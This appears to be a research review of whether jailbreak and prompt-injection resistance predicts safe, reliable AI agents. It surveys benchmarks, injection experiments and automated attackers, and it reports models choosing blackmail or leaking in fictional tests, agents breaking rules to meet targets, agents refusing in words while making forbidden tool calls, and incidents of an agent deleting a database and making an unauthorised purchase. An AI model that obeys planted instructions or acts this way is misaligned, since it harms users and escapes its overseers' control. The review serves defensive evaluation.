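These gains are real, but withstanding a single attempt is an easy test. Opus 4.5 also looked strong until attackers could try repeatedly, though it still did better than rivals such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, against which The Decoder reported attack success rates as high as 92%. A low single-attempt rate can therefore correctly identify the more resistant product but poorly predict how well it would withstand a persistent attacker. Gray Swan's chemical weapons result for GPT-6.2 Astra has the same limitation because it measures the chance of a successful attack in one attempt.

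Results can also differ greatly between direct and indirect attacks on the same model. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed against about 0.05% of direct attacks but 3.77% of indirect ones. For the newer GPT-6 Sol, the rates in Cross (2026), *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, work out to 0.01% and 2.87%. At 2.87%, an attacker would have about a 25% chance of succeeding within ten tries if the tries were independent, yet a customer who saw only the direct result might think that OpenAI had solved the problem.

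Some of the improvement extends to harder attacks. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, including over longer interactions.

As models improve, easy tests stop distinguishing between them. OpenAI says it built the stronger automated attacker in *GPT-Red* (2026) partly because its latest models had already reached the top of the commonly used robustness tests. PromptArmor, a security company, says its *FrontierBreach* benchmark is the only one known to have produced a successful attack on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. The benchmark's tasks are long pieces of office work, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending trades. PromptArmor has a commercial reason to advertise a harder test than its competitors'. If its claim is right, though, Gemini 4 Carbon would get a perfect score on every other known benchmark and still be vulnerable to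 attack.

A short instruction can also turn a failure on a fixed attack into a pass. Reflection planted one unchanging message in material that 11 models read, and the message hijacked Inkling 1T in 43.4% of episodes on one of two benchmarks. After Reflection added a short policy to the agent's standing instructions to treat such material as data, the rate fell to 1.1%. Reflection notes that the test doesn't cover attackers who adapt their message.

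The planted message succeeded against Reflection's own model, Beam, in 3.1% of episodes without the policy and 0.3% with it. Reflection also hired Gray Swan to attack Beam with an automated system that could try up to 200 times per scenario. Individual injections rarely worked, but in most scenarios at least one did. The two tests used different software and tasks, so comparing them doesn't show how much the policy helps against the stronger attacker. They do show that 0.3% would be a misleading estimate of Beam's risk of being hijacked.

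### Agents too inept to finish the attack

A hijacked agent does harm only if it starts obeying the attacker and then completes the attacker's task. Evtimov and colleagues examined both steps in WASP, a 2025 benchmark for agents that use websites. Many of the agents they hijacked started the attacker's task but weren't capable enough to finish it, which the researchers called "security by incompetence".

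The same effect can still make a weak agent look safer than it is. Nemotron 3 Ultra had an attack success rate of 4.6% on the harder of Reflection's two injection benchmarks, but it completed only 21.7% of its users' legitimate tasks there, even without an attack. The *Beam Model Technical Report* warns that the low success rate "partly reflects not acting at all". If attackers' tasks were about as hard for it as users' tasks, the 4.6% success rate would mean it had started to obey in roughly 21% of the attacks. This estimate is rough because an attacker's task, such as forwarding a security code, may be much easier than a user's.

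Greater capability can therefore make an unchanged weakness more dangerous. The share of attacks that do harm is

share in which the agent starts to obey × share of those in which it finishes.

Suppose an old agent starts to obey in 40% of attacks and finishes the task in 10% of those, so 4% of attacks do harm. The company replaces it with a better model that starts to obey in 20% of attacks but finishes the task in 80% of those. Now 16% of attacks do harm, so the company's risk has quadrupled even though the new model starts to obey half as often.

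Long attacks gain the most from better agents. If a theft takes five steps and the agent gets each one right 70% of the time, it completes the theft about 17% of the time. At 97% per step, it completes the theft about 86% of the time. An attack that wasn't worth planning against last year's agent may therefore become practical even if the attack and the defences stay the same.

More capable agents aren't necessarily more dangerous overall, because they can also be better at resisting attacks. In Reflection's tests, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash completed more than 80% of legitimate tasks on both benchmarks and never carried out the planted instruction. But a tester who records only completed attacks can't tell whether an agent recognised the trick or tried to follow the instruction and couldn't. The company should count such an attempt as failing a trivial attack before it upgrades to a model that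 can complete the attack.

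## Do models that resist trivial attacks also behave safely as agents?

The comparisons so far have been between different attacks. A company that plans to deploy an agent also needs to know whether a model that refuses harmful requests in chat will behave safely once it has tools.

Models that resist jailbreaks also seem more likely to refuse harmful tasks that users request when they act as agents. There is little evidence that they are better at other kinds of safe behaviour, such as ignoring instructions hidden in a web page, following rules under pressure, or doing ordinary work correctly.

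A jailbreak score could mislead the company by making every model look safer than it will be with tools, or by ranking the models in the wrong order. There is strong evidence that chat results overstate how safe models will be with tools. The evidence about ranking is more limited and depends on the kind of harm.

### Refusing in chat and complying with tools

Kumar, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents*, gave 100 harmful tasks to models in chat and then to browser agents built on the same models. Without any jailbreak, GPT-4o attempted 12% of the tasks in chat and 74% as an agent. Agents built on Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 attempted only 11% and 10%. Ordinary chat jailbreaks also worked on the agents. When the researchers could also use four of these jailbreaks, the Llama agent attempted 75% of the tasks.

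Giving the chat models tools barely changed how often they refused. Adding a web page of about 25,000 tokens also made little difference, except with Gemini 1.5. Kumar and colleagues suspect that refusal training had mostly covered short conversations and few agent tasks. That would be a case of mismatched generalization, in which safety training doesn't carry over to situations it didn't cover. These models are obsolete, but the explanation may still apply. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) reports a similar gap, in which a web agent complied with 46.6% of malicious tasks, all of which its underlying model had refused.

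Newer models also refuse requests in writing while still acting on them. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in more than 17,000 trials with simulated tools. When the standing instructions urged the models to use their tools, 79% of GPT-5.2's written refusals came with a forbidden tool call, compared with 7% of Claude's. The study graded the last message, after the tool calls had ended, so a model may sometimes have opened private records, seen what they were and then declined to share them. That is better than sharing them, but refusing after making a payment doesn't reverse it.

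The standing instructions also changed how the models ranked. Under neutral instructions, DeepSeek V3.2 was the worst of the six, avoiding forbidden calls in 21% of trials. Under the instructions that encouraged tool use, it was second best at 50%, mainly because it used its tools less. Adding a short instruction to check that a request was authorised raised GPT-5.2's figure from 31% to 73%. A ranking made under one set of instructions may therefore not hold for a company that writes its own.

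### How much one refusal is worth

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, tested whether models that refuse a request in chat also refuse it when they have tools available. They gave five open-weight models 384 harmful requests in finance, healthcare, education and law. The table shows how often each model then made an unsafe tool call. The last column is calculated from their published rates.

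| Model | Requests refused in chat | Unsafe calls on requests it had refused | Unsafe calls on the other requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 62% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 29% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 23% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 24% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 14% |

A refusal in chat was some evidence of safety in every model. Llama made unsafe calls about half as often on the requests it had refused as on the rest. The difference was much smaller for Qwen.

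The chat scores were less useful for choosing between models. Qwen and Llama refused about equally often in chat, but Qwen made unsafe calls on 54% of all harmful requests and Llama on 29%. Across the five models, the rank correlation between refusing in chat and avoiding unsafe calls was about −0.1, but five models are far too few to rule out a strong positive or negative correlation.

Command R looks safest partly because it uses tools so little. It called a tool for only 11% of the harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe. It also used tools for only 40% of harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama. Cartagena and Teixeira found a similar pattern in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which avoided forbidden calls far more often than its rivals under neutral instructions, largely by not using tools at all. But not using tools is often the right response to a harmful request, and it is a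 weakness only if the model also fails to use them for a customer's legitimate work.

Gupta and colleagues also looked for a common cause inside the models. They compared each model's internal activity on harmful and harmless chat requests and used the difference as a signal associated with refusing. In four of the five models, this signal was weaker when tools were available. In all five, a weaker signal predicted an unsafe call. If you picked one unsafe response and one safe one at random, the signal would be weaker in the unsafe one 76% to 86% of the time.

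The researchers then restored the signal to the strength it has in chat. This prevented 13% to 34% of the unsafe calls in four models and 90% in Gemma, mostly by stopping the model from calling any tool. Refusing in chat and acting safely with tools therefore seem to partly share a cause, but many of the unsafe calls have a different cause.

Training experiments are consistent with this partial link. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) reports that teaching models to refuse in text sometimes made them withhold harmful tool calls too. In three combinations of model and training method, the models did this and still made 95% to 99% of harmless calls. In other models, the training damaged tool use itself, and two stopped calling tools even for harmless requests. The researchers ran each combination only once, so the successes need repeating.

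### Taking capability out of the comparison

To find out whether jailbreak scores rank agents correctly, researchers have to compare many models on both. They also have to adjust for capability.

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) showed that a safety score can closely follow capability. The researchers combined 12 capability tests into a single score, using the weighting that best separated the models, and compared it with safety benchmarks. Among chat models, capability had a correlation of 0.79 with MT-Bench, a conversation test then commonly used to measure alignment. Capability tests had an average correlation of only about 0.68 with one another, so MT-Bench looked like another capability test. A developer could have trained a larger model, seen its MT-Bench score rise and announced progress on safety, which the paper calls "safetywashing".

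The most direct evidence on jailbreaks and agents comes from *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026), which accounts for this problem. The study ran up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 through the same tests.

| Test | What the model faces | What earns a good score |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak test | 50 forbidden requests, each inside three published jailbreak templates | Not giving harmful help |
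| AgentHarm | 44 harmful tasks that take several steps with tools | Completing little of the task |
| InjecAgent | 300 cases with instructions planted in the results of tool calls | Not obeying the planted instructions |
| R-Judge | 571 records of agents at work | Telling safe records from unsafe ones |
| Blackmail and leaking | 100 decisions in fictional scenarios | Doing neither |
| tau2-bench | 40 retail customer-service tasks with a simulated customer | Completing the task |

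The jailbreak templates date from 2023 and anyone can copy them, so they count as trivial attacks. The researchers measured capability by averaging standardised scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. They calculated rank correlations between the safety tests, adjusting for capability.

| | Jailbreak resistance | Avoiding blackmail and leaking | Success on tau2-bench |
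|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (unadjusted) | +0.08 | −0.44 | +0.60 |
| AgentHarm safety | +0.72 | +0.13 | −0.23 |
| InjecAgent robustness | +0.21 | +0.28 | +0.16 |
| R-Judge, harmless records recognised | −0.11 | +0.37 | −0.09 |

Of the adjusted figures, only the +0.72 is clearly more than chance. It means models that resisted old jailbreaks in chat also tended to do less harmful work when a user gave them tools and a harmful task. Capability, at least as MMLU and GPQA measure it, doesn't explain the link, because it had almost no relation to jailbreak resistance in this group.

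### How far to trust the +0.72

The +0.72 correlation comes from 19 models made by eight developers. When Wang and colleagues recalculated it with different mixes of those developers, they got a 95% interval from +0.17 to +0.97. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, a correlation of +0.72 means that, of two equally capable models, the one with the better jailbreak score would also be safer on AgentHarm about 76% of the time. At the ends of the interval, the share would be 56% or 93%, so the jailbreak score could be anything from slightly better than a coin toss to an excellent guide.

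Two other models had no usable AgentHarm result. Wang and colleagues tried every possible score for both, and the correlation stayed between +0.46 and +0.78. But if both had scored 0.90 for safety, the interval would run from −0.22 to +0.90, which includes zero.

Incompetence looks like a less likely explanation for the link. AgentHarm counts an agent's failed attempts as safe, but when the researchers replaced the AgentHarm score with how often each model refused, the correlation fell only to +0.67. A habit of refusing everything doesn't explain the link well either, since models that were safer on AgentHarm didn't refuse more harmless requests.

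The larger problem is that the two tests overlap. Both give the model a harmful request and score whether it complies. The +0.72 correlation therefore shows that willingness to comply with harmful requests carries over from chat to work with tools. That is useful to know, since many models refuse in chat but then act when given tools, but it is not evidence that jailbreak resistance makes an agent safe in general.

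The number of jailbreaks also matters. With only one of the three templates, half of the jailbreak-tested models refused every request, so the test could not distinguish between them. The correlation with AgentHarm based on that template alone was +0.50. Buyers comparing models should therefore use several public jailbreaks, even if each is trivial.

### Injections, blackmail and ordinary work

Jailbreak resistance was much more weakly correlated with resisting planted instructions. The correlation was +0.21, with an interval from −0.36 to +0.67, so the true correlation could be fairly strong or negative. AgentHarm and InjecAgent scores can't replace each other, because some models do well on one and poorly on the other. Llama 3.1 8B had the best AgentHarm score of the 18 models that completed all three main safety benchmarks, at 0.89 out of 1, but scored only 0.32 on InjecAgent. GPT-4o mini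 scored 0.31 on AgentHarm and 0.89 on InjecAgent.

A weak link would make sense if jailbreaks and injections succeed for largely different reasons. An injection may ask for something that looks harmless, such as forwarding an email, so training a model to recognise dangerous requests may not help it resist injections.

The evidence on blackmail and leaking is indirect. AgentHarm safety, which correlates with jailbreak resistance, had an adjusted correlation of only +0.13 with avoiding blackmail and leaking. Wang and colleagues estimate that they had about a 35% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.4, so they could easily have missed a moderate link. More capable models did somewhat worse on this test in the original group, with a correlation of −0.44. That correlation weakened to −0.16 after the researchers added newer models, bringing the total to 40, and neither value is statistically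 distinguishable from zero.

None of the safety scores had a detectable correlation with success on tau2-bench, but this doesn't show that safety and ordinary competence are unrelated. The adjusted correlations ranged from −0.23 to +0.19, and the study could reliably detect only correlations stronger than about 0.62. The interval for AgentHarm, −0.79 to +0.23, is consistent with a strong negative correlation. Another limitation is that tau2-bench measures average success, not reliability.

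An earlier result from the same project shows how easily a correlation across a few models can mislead. Across 18 models, AgentHarm safety had almost no correlation (+0.02) with recognising harmless records on R-Judge. Among the first seven models, the correlation had been −0.64, which suggested that models that refused harmful tasks were also prone to false alarms. When the researchers repeatedly drew seven of the 18 models at random, a quarter of the draws produced a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. The 18-model correlation also ranged from −0.22 to +0.39 when they left out one developer at a time.

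### Differences between developers

Wang and colleagues later extended the jailbreak and blackmail tests to 41 models from 12 developers. OpenAI's o3-mini avoided blackmail and leaking in 99% of decisions, Grok 4.3 in 70% and DeepSeek-V3 in 19%, although the three had similar capability scores. Among the more capable models, jailbreak safety scores ranged from 0.45 to 0.99.

After the researchers adjusted for capability, differences between developers accounted for roughly a third of the remaining variation in blackmail and leaking and over half in jailbreak resistance. These estimates cover only the seven developers with at least three models. They are consistent with Davies's finding that resistance depends more on a developer's effort than on a model's intelligence, though the study can't show what the developers did differently.

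This makes a jailbreak failure better evidence about the developer, but a developer can neglect one kind of safety and still do fairly well on another. Mistral Large had a jailbreak safety score of 0.09, tied for the worst AgentHarm score of the 18 models, and chose blackmail or leaking in 85% of decisions. Yet it scored 0.81 on InjecAgent, better than Gemini 2.5 Flash or DeepSeek-V3. A buyer who rejected it for failing old jailbreaks would have avoided a model that did badly on two other tests, but would have learned little about its resistance to prompt injection.

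### Do agent benchmarks agree with one another?

A jailbreak score could predict results on all agent benchmarks only if those benchmarks agreed about which models are safe. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, ran 12 newer models on four benchmarks: AgentHarm, InjecAgent, AgentDojo (a second injection test), and ODCV-Bench, which measures whether agents break ethical, legal or safety rules to meet a performance target.

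They summarised the agreement with Kendall's W, which extends rank correlation to more than two tests. If m tests rank n models without ties, then

W = 12 × S / (m² × (n³ − n)).

S is the sum of the squared differences between each model's total rank across the tests and the average total. W is 1 if all the tests produce the same order. Unrelated orders give 1/m on average, or 0.25 for four tests. Li and colleagues found a W of 0.10 across the 11 models with complete results, which corresponds to an average correlation of about −0.2 between pairs of tests. Random orders would produce at least this much agreement 94% of the time.

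The table gives the results for four of the models on the three tests that separated them. Higher figures are less safe.

| Model | AgentHarm (harmful tasks) | AgentDojo (injections) | ODCV-Bench (rule-breaking) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4% | 100% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6% | 100% | 12% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 100% | 45% |
| Grok 4.20 | 74% | 40% | 67% |

Models that were more susceptible to AgentDojo's injections tended to break fewer rules on ODCV-Bench (Kendall's rank correlation was −0.53), but this result was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. If there were no link, a correlation that strong would occur by chance about 1.6% of the time. Because Li and colleagues compared six pairs of tests, the strongest of the six results needed a probability below about 0.8% to count as significant.

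There are also reasons to doubt the scores behind the negative link. The models that failed every AgentDojo attack resisted all 50 InjecAgent attacks, although both benchmarks test injections. Li and colleagues suggest that highly capable agents follow every instruction, including planted ones, but this doesn't explain why those agents ignored the ones in InjecAgent. The researchers calculated AgentDojo's attack rate as one minus the benchmark's security score. If they misread the direction of that score, the correlation would be +0.53 instead of −0.53, and the benchmarks would agree much better. This is only a possibility, but someone should repeat the test before anyone relies on the negative link.

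InjecAgent also contributed almost nothing to W because it could hardly rank the models. Ten of the 11 had an attack success rate of zero, and one attack in 50 succeeded against the other, Grok 4.20. The W of 0.10 across the four tests is therefore weaker evidence of disagreement than it appears.

The comparison between AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench avoids both of these problems. The rank correlation between their published scores is about 0.3 across the 11 models, which could easily be due to chance. It falls to about 0.1 without Grok 4.20, the worst model on both. A very poor score for harmful compliance may be a warning sign of rule-breaking under pressure, but among the other models, the score barely predicted it. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 had the same AgentHarm score, yet Gemini broke rules nearly four times as often.

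### Even chat safety has several parts

The difference between chat and agent tests may not be the only reason one safety score fails to predict another. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) collected answers from 192 models on eight chat benchmarks with more than 5,000 questions. None of the benchmarks tested agents, so the study can't show how agents behave, but it covered far more models than the agent studies did.

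Item response theory comes from the study of human exams. It treats each question as having a difficulty, b, and a discrimination, a, which is how sharply the question separates strong candidates from weak ones. The chance that a model with ability θ gives the safe answer is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (θ − b))).

A model's "ability" here means its tendency to give the answer that the benchmark rewards. If a question has difficulty 0 and discrimination 2, a model with ability 1 gives the safe answer about 88% of the time, and a model with ability −1 gives it about 12% of the time. If the discrimination were 0.5, the figures would be about 62% and 38%, so the tester would learn much less from one answer.

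The researchers estimated each model's ability on each benchmark, then looked for a smaller set of underlying factors that could explain the results. They used the 134 models with complete scores. One factor explained 47% of the variation between models, and three explained 77%. They labelled the three factors "refusal strictness", "truthfulness" and "contextual harm". Refusal strictness had a correlation of 0.65 with contextual harm but only 0.01 with truthfulness, so knowing how firmly a model refuses did not help predict whether it tells the truth.

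HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, two common tests of whether models refuse harmful requests, correlated at 0.89. Both correlated at about −0.7 with a test that rewards models for answering harmless requests that look dangerous. Averaging several refusal tests would therefore reward a model for refusing everything. R-Judge's official score has a similar flaw, because a program that labelled every record unsafe would score 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models that Wang and colleagues tested.

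Fonseca Rivera and colleagues warn that the factor names only label patterns in the scores, and that they can't clearly decide between two factors and three. They also say that reproducing a benchmark's results with fewer questions doesn't show that the benchmark predicts safety in deployment. Still, if a refusal score can't stand in for truthfulness in chat, there is little reason to assume it can stand in for every kind of safe behaviour in an agent.

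### Choosing a test for the harm

A jailbreak score is most useful to a company whose main worry is misuse by its own users. A bank that fears customers will use its agent for fraud could use jailbreak results to narrow its choice of models. It should then give the remaining models tools and realistic fraudulent requests, and record what they do, because a model can decline a request in its reply and still make the transfer.

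For an agent that reads strangers' emails, an injection test is a better first check than a jailbreak test. A jailbreak score, whether good or bad, may not show how well a model ignores instructions planted in an email. An agent that works towards sales or performance targets needs its own test of whether it breaks rules to reach them. On present evidence, a jailbreak score can't replace that test, although a score as bad as Grok 4.20's on harmful tasks would be a reason for concern. Studies have also found no link between jailbreak scores and how well models complete ordinary tasks, but they are too small to rule one out.

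Developers' current defenses could weaken even the link with harmful requests. A filter that blocks dangerous answers in chat would improve a jailbreak score, but it would not stop a harmful tool call unless it also checked the agent's actions before they ran.

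## Do small disturbances expose unreliable work when nobody is attacking?

An agent that misreads "pls cancel my sub, thx" and cancels the wrong subscription causes a loss, even though the customer meant no harm. If attacks work because models react to wording that shouldn't matter, the same sensitivity could cause errors in ordinary work, and a successful trivial attack would be a warning of both further attacks and ordinary errors. Harmless rewording does make many agents less accurate, but it is still unknown whether those agents are also the easiest to attack.

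### Measuring reliability apart from accuracy

The fullest attempt to measure how agents fail without an attacker comes from Princeton University. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, were partly responding to incidents such as the deletion of a production database by Replit's coding agent and an unauthorised purchase by OpenAI's Operator. They took four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power:

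- Consistency: does the agent get the same result when it repeats a task?
- Robustness: does it cope when conditions change?
- Predictability: does its stated confidence match its results?
- Safety: how often does it break rules, and how much harm follows?

The first version, from February 2026, covered 14 models, and the final one covers 15. The team tested each model on two benchmarks, GAIA and tau-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. In tau-bench, the agent serves simulated airline customers who want refunds or changed bookings. The team used only 26 of tau-bench's 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the rest.

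Each agent attempted each task five times under identical conditions. If an agent succeeds in a share p of its attempts at a task, its consistency on that task is (2p − 1)². An agent that succeeds all five times or fails all five times gets a perfect score of 1. Four successes give 0.36, and three give 0.04.

Reliability improved much less than accuracy. In Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0% across the 15 models, but overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87 out of 1. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. The tracker's newest models are these two and Gemini 3.5 Flash, from April and May 2026, so Claude Fable 5 and later models are missing.

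More accurate agents still tend to be more reliable. The rank correlation between accuracy and reliability in the tracker is about 0.88, partly because of how reliability is scored. Predictability makes up a third of the overall reliability score, and an agent that always claimed to be certain would get a predictability score equal to its accuracy, so some of the gain in reliability may be the gain in accuracy counted again. The overall score leaves out safety because an average could hide a rare disaster.

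In *New Paper*, a plain-language account of their work, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan give reasons they could be wrong. Their choice of measures is partly subjective, and reliability might stop mattering if accuracy rises far enough, which they think would mean 99.9% to 99.999% for an agent working alone in a high-stakes setting. They also accept that reliability isn't necessarily improving slowly just because it is improving more slowly than accuracy. A straight line through the results would reach perfect reliability in about three years, but they expect going from 99% to 99.9% to be as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

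### Rewording the same task

The measure that most resembles a trivial attack is prompt robustness. The Princeton team had a language model rewrite each task five times in the way a hurried person might type it, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments but the same information. Then

prompt robustness = accuracy on reworded tasks / accuracy on the originals, capped at 1.

An agent that solves 80% of the original tasks and 68% of the reworded ones scores 0.85. Another that solves 40% and 38% scores 0.95, although most customers would be better off with the first.

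The ratio can also hide sensitivity to wording. If rewording makes an agent fail 15 tasks it had solved and solve 15 it had failed, its score is 1, even though 30 customers got a different result because of how they worded their requests. The cap causes a smaller error in the other direction, because chance can push a score below 1 but not above it. An agent unaffected by wording will therefore average slightly less than 1.

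The team also simulated technical faults, such as timeouts and server errors, with a 20% chance of a fault at each call. Many agents handled these faults better than casually typed requests. In Princeton's tracker, the median score is 1.00 for robustness to faults and 0.87 for prompt robustness, which ranges from 0.76 to 0.96. Accuracy is a poor guide to prompt robustness, since the rank correlation between them across 15 models is only about 0.15, which could easily be due to chance.

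Rewording reduced accuracy more in open-ended work. Most leading models lost little accuracy on the airline tasks, but several lost a lot on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an airline's booking system limits the harm from a misreading because it allows only a few valid actions. On GAIA, a slightly different reading can lead the agent to run a different web search, and the error grows with each step.

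Smaller studies also find modest losses. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) reports that synonyms, rewording and irrelevant text lowered reliability by 8.8% across two models. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) tested agents after cosmetic changes to the screens they operated. The share of tasks that a Claude agent completed in all three runs fell from 61.2% to 55.7%. GPT-5's share fell from 45.4% to 41.6%, and Kimi's hardly changed. Only the Claude agent's loss was statistically significant, but that agent was still the most dependable of the three.

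### Irrelevant sentences

Adding an irrelevant sentence resembles prompt injection more closely, because the model should disregard the added text. *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (2025) cites a 2023 finding that adding one irrelevant sentence to a school maths problem noticeably lowered accuracy.

Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, don't always do better. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) describes simple questions padded with either irrelevant figures, such as probabilities, or irrelevant Python code. On the questions with figures, every model was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but the accuracy of OpenAI's o3 stayed steadier than that of Claude Opus 4 or DeepSeek R1 as the reasoning grew longer. On the questions with code, Claude Opus 4 fell from near-perfect accuracy without reasoning to about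 80% when it reasoned at length, while o3 improved. *DAGGER* (2026) found that reasoning models beat ordinary ones on maths problems in Bengali but still lost 14 to 20 percentage points when the problems contained distractions.

One explanation is that a reasoning model can use the irrelevant detail in its reasoning. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) reports that one small reasoning model gave far more weight to the irrelevant words when it got such problems wrong than when it got them right. *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026) found that reasoning models mentioned irrelevant objects in pictures more often than the models they were built from, especially in wrong answers. Neither result proves that the distraction caused the error, since a model may turn to irrelevant details after its reasoning has already gone wrong. Most of these models are small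 or date from 2025, so the percentages are a poor guide to how today's best agents perform.

### One weakness or two?

Princeton's framework excludes deliberate attacks, so it can't by itself show that resistance to attack and reliability are correlated. Rabanser and colleagues leave open how attacks relate to their four dimensions. Their customer-service tests do check whether an agent gives in to emotional appeals or false claims of authority, but no attacker was trying to find an appeal that works.

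The common-cause hypothesis is that sensitivity to surface wording produces both failures under attack and failures in ordinary use. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) describes jailbreaking as "a failure of invariance", because rewording a harmful request changes the model's answer even though the intent is the same. An agent that books the right flight for "Friday morning" and the wrong one for "Friday AM" has failed in a similar way.

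Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into a training method in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*. They took a model's own answer to a plain request and trained it to give the same answer when the request came with irrelevant cues. On one set of harmful requests, this cut the success of jailbreaks against Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.8% to 2.9%, although the model also refused more harmless requests. The method also reduced sycophancy (here, accepting a user's wrong answer to a factual question). But the researchers trained for the two problems separately, and the fact that one method reduces both doesn't prove that they share a cause.

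Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) ran a better test in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*. They trained a model against one problem and measured others. The results below are all for Gemma 3 27B.

| The model trained to withstand | Sycophancy, relative to the untrained model | Jailbreak success |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (untrained) | 1.00 | 49% |
| Wrong suggestions from users | 0.04 | 47% |
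| Jailbreaks | 0.42 | 51% |
| Repeated rejection of its answers | 0.94 | 87% |

Training against jailbreaks more than halved sycophancy but failed to reduce jailbreaks on this model, so it is very unlikely to have fixed a common cause of both. Training against wrong suggestions almost eliminated sycophancy but left jailbreaks about as successful as before. Teaching the model to stay calm and keep helping after repeated rejection made it much easier to jailbreak. Gautam and colleagues conclude that training carries over when two situations call for the same correction, and can backfire when they call for opposite corrections.

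An attack's success may also depend less on exact wording than the hypothesis requires. *GitInject* (2026) tested two prompt injections against a coding agent, with ten rewordings of each. All worked when placed in a configuration file, and none worked in the description of a proposed code change. This was one model with a single run per wording, but it suggests that the agent was responding to where an instruction came from. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) fits better with a broader form of the hypothesis, in which irrelevant context matters more than phrasing. Giving a model a personality trait unrelated to safety changed how well it resisted jailbreaks, and describing the same trait in other words had a similar effect.

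The rival hypothesis is that developers train attack resistance as a separate skill. Two findings support it. Davies found that developers' effort matters more than a model's intelligence, and Dziemian and colleagues found no significant correlation between capability and attack success in the competition they analysed. Direct training also works to some extent. In *AdvSim2Real* (2026), researchers trained web agents against an attacker that was itself improving. The final attacker made the untrained agent fail 46.0% of the tasks it could otherwise do, compared with 37.2% for the trained agent.

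Uneven progress also suggests that failures under attack and failures in ordinary work have different causes. Mythos Preview resisted injections far better than Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's browser tests, but Princeton found only modest improvement in prompt robustness among the latest models. If one weakness caused both kinds of failure, such a large drop in successful attacks should probably have brought a more visible gain in ordinary work. The comparison is rough because the models and tests differ.

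Both hypotheses could also be partly true. The same weakness may have originally made models vulnerable to attacks and unreliable when nobody was attacking, and developers may then have trained them to resist attacks without fixing it. In that case, a high attack success rate could still be a warning of unreliable work, but a low rate would be little evidence of how reliably a model works when nobody is attacking.

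The two kinds of test could disagree even if the failures have a common cause, because one samples ordinary wordings and the other searches for the worst. Suppose one wording in 1,000 makes an agent ignore a spending limit. A test with five random rewordings has about a 0.5% chance of including such a wording, so the agent would almost certainly pass. An attacker who tries 1,000 random rewordings has a 63% chance of finding one.

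### A study that would join the two

No published study appears to have measured the same agents' resistance to both attacks and harmless rewording. Wang and colleagues' comparison with tau2-bench covered only average success. *AgentNoiseBench* (2026) tests agents with realistic mistakes by users and tools, and *When Non-Adversarial Noise Hurts Learning* (2026) introduces a benchmark whose disturbances are harmless by design. Neither was designed to measure resistance to planted instructions.

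*INFUSE* (2026) comes closer, because it measures both how often agents obey planted instructions and how well they do the same tasks without an attack. On average, 19.6% of attacks succeeded. GPT-5 often treated a planted instruction as a legitimate part of the job, and it completed the user's task in 94.3% of attacked runs. A company that checked only whether tasks were finished would miss most of these attacks. But the study doesn't test harmless rewording.

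A joint study could take 200 routine tasks, such as refunds and bookings, whose outcomes a program can check in a database. Each agent would attempt four versions of every task, with five attempts per version.

| Version | What it measures |
|---|---|
| The original | Ordinary success, and variation between runs |
| Reworded, with the same meaning | Sensitivity to wording |
| With an irrelevant sentence added | Distraction |
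| With a planted instruction in the same place, about as long as that sentence | Resistance to injection |

A separate set of harmful requests, presented both plainly and inside several public jailbreaks, would measure how well a model resists misuse by its users. The set needs many prompts because identically trained models break on different jailbreaks (*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, 2026).

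Repeated runs matter because an agent's results vary even without any disturbance. *AdvSim2Real* compared 9,449 pairs of clean and attacked runs. In 29.1% of the pairs, the agent did well without the attack and badly with it, but in 5.5% it did better under attack, which the paper attributes to variation between runs. Researchers who ran each version only once would mistake some of this variation for sensitivity to the disturbance. They should also record whether the agent finished the user's task under attack, because *RAISED* (2026) warns that an agent can look resistant because it gives up early.

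The study would need about 40 models from at least ten developers. If the models were independent, it would detect a true correlation of 0.5 about nine times in ten. The detection rate would be lower with several models from each developer, because those models would not be fully independent.

It would be evidence against attack resistance being a separate skill if, among equally accurate models, those whose performance dropped most after rewording also obeyed the most planted instructions. The evidence would be stronger if this pattern held among models from the same developer. A correlation near zero would be evidence against a strong common cause, although 40 models would be too few to rule out a correlation weaker than about 0.3.

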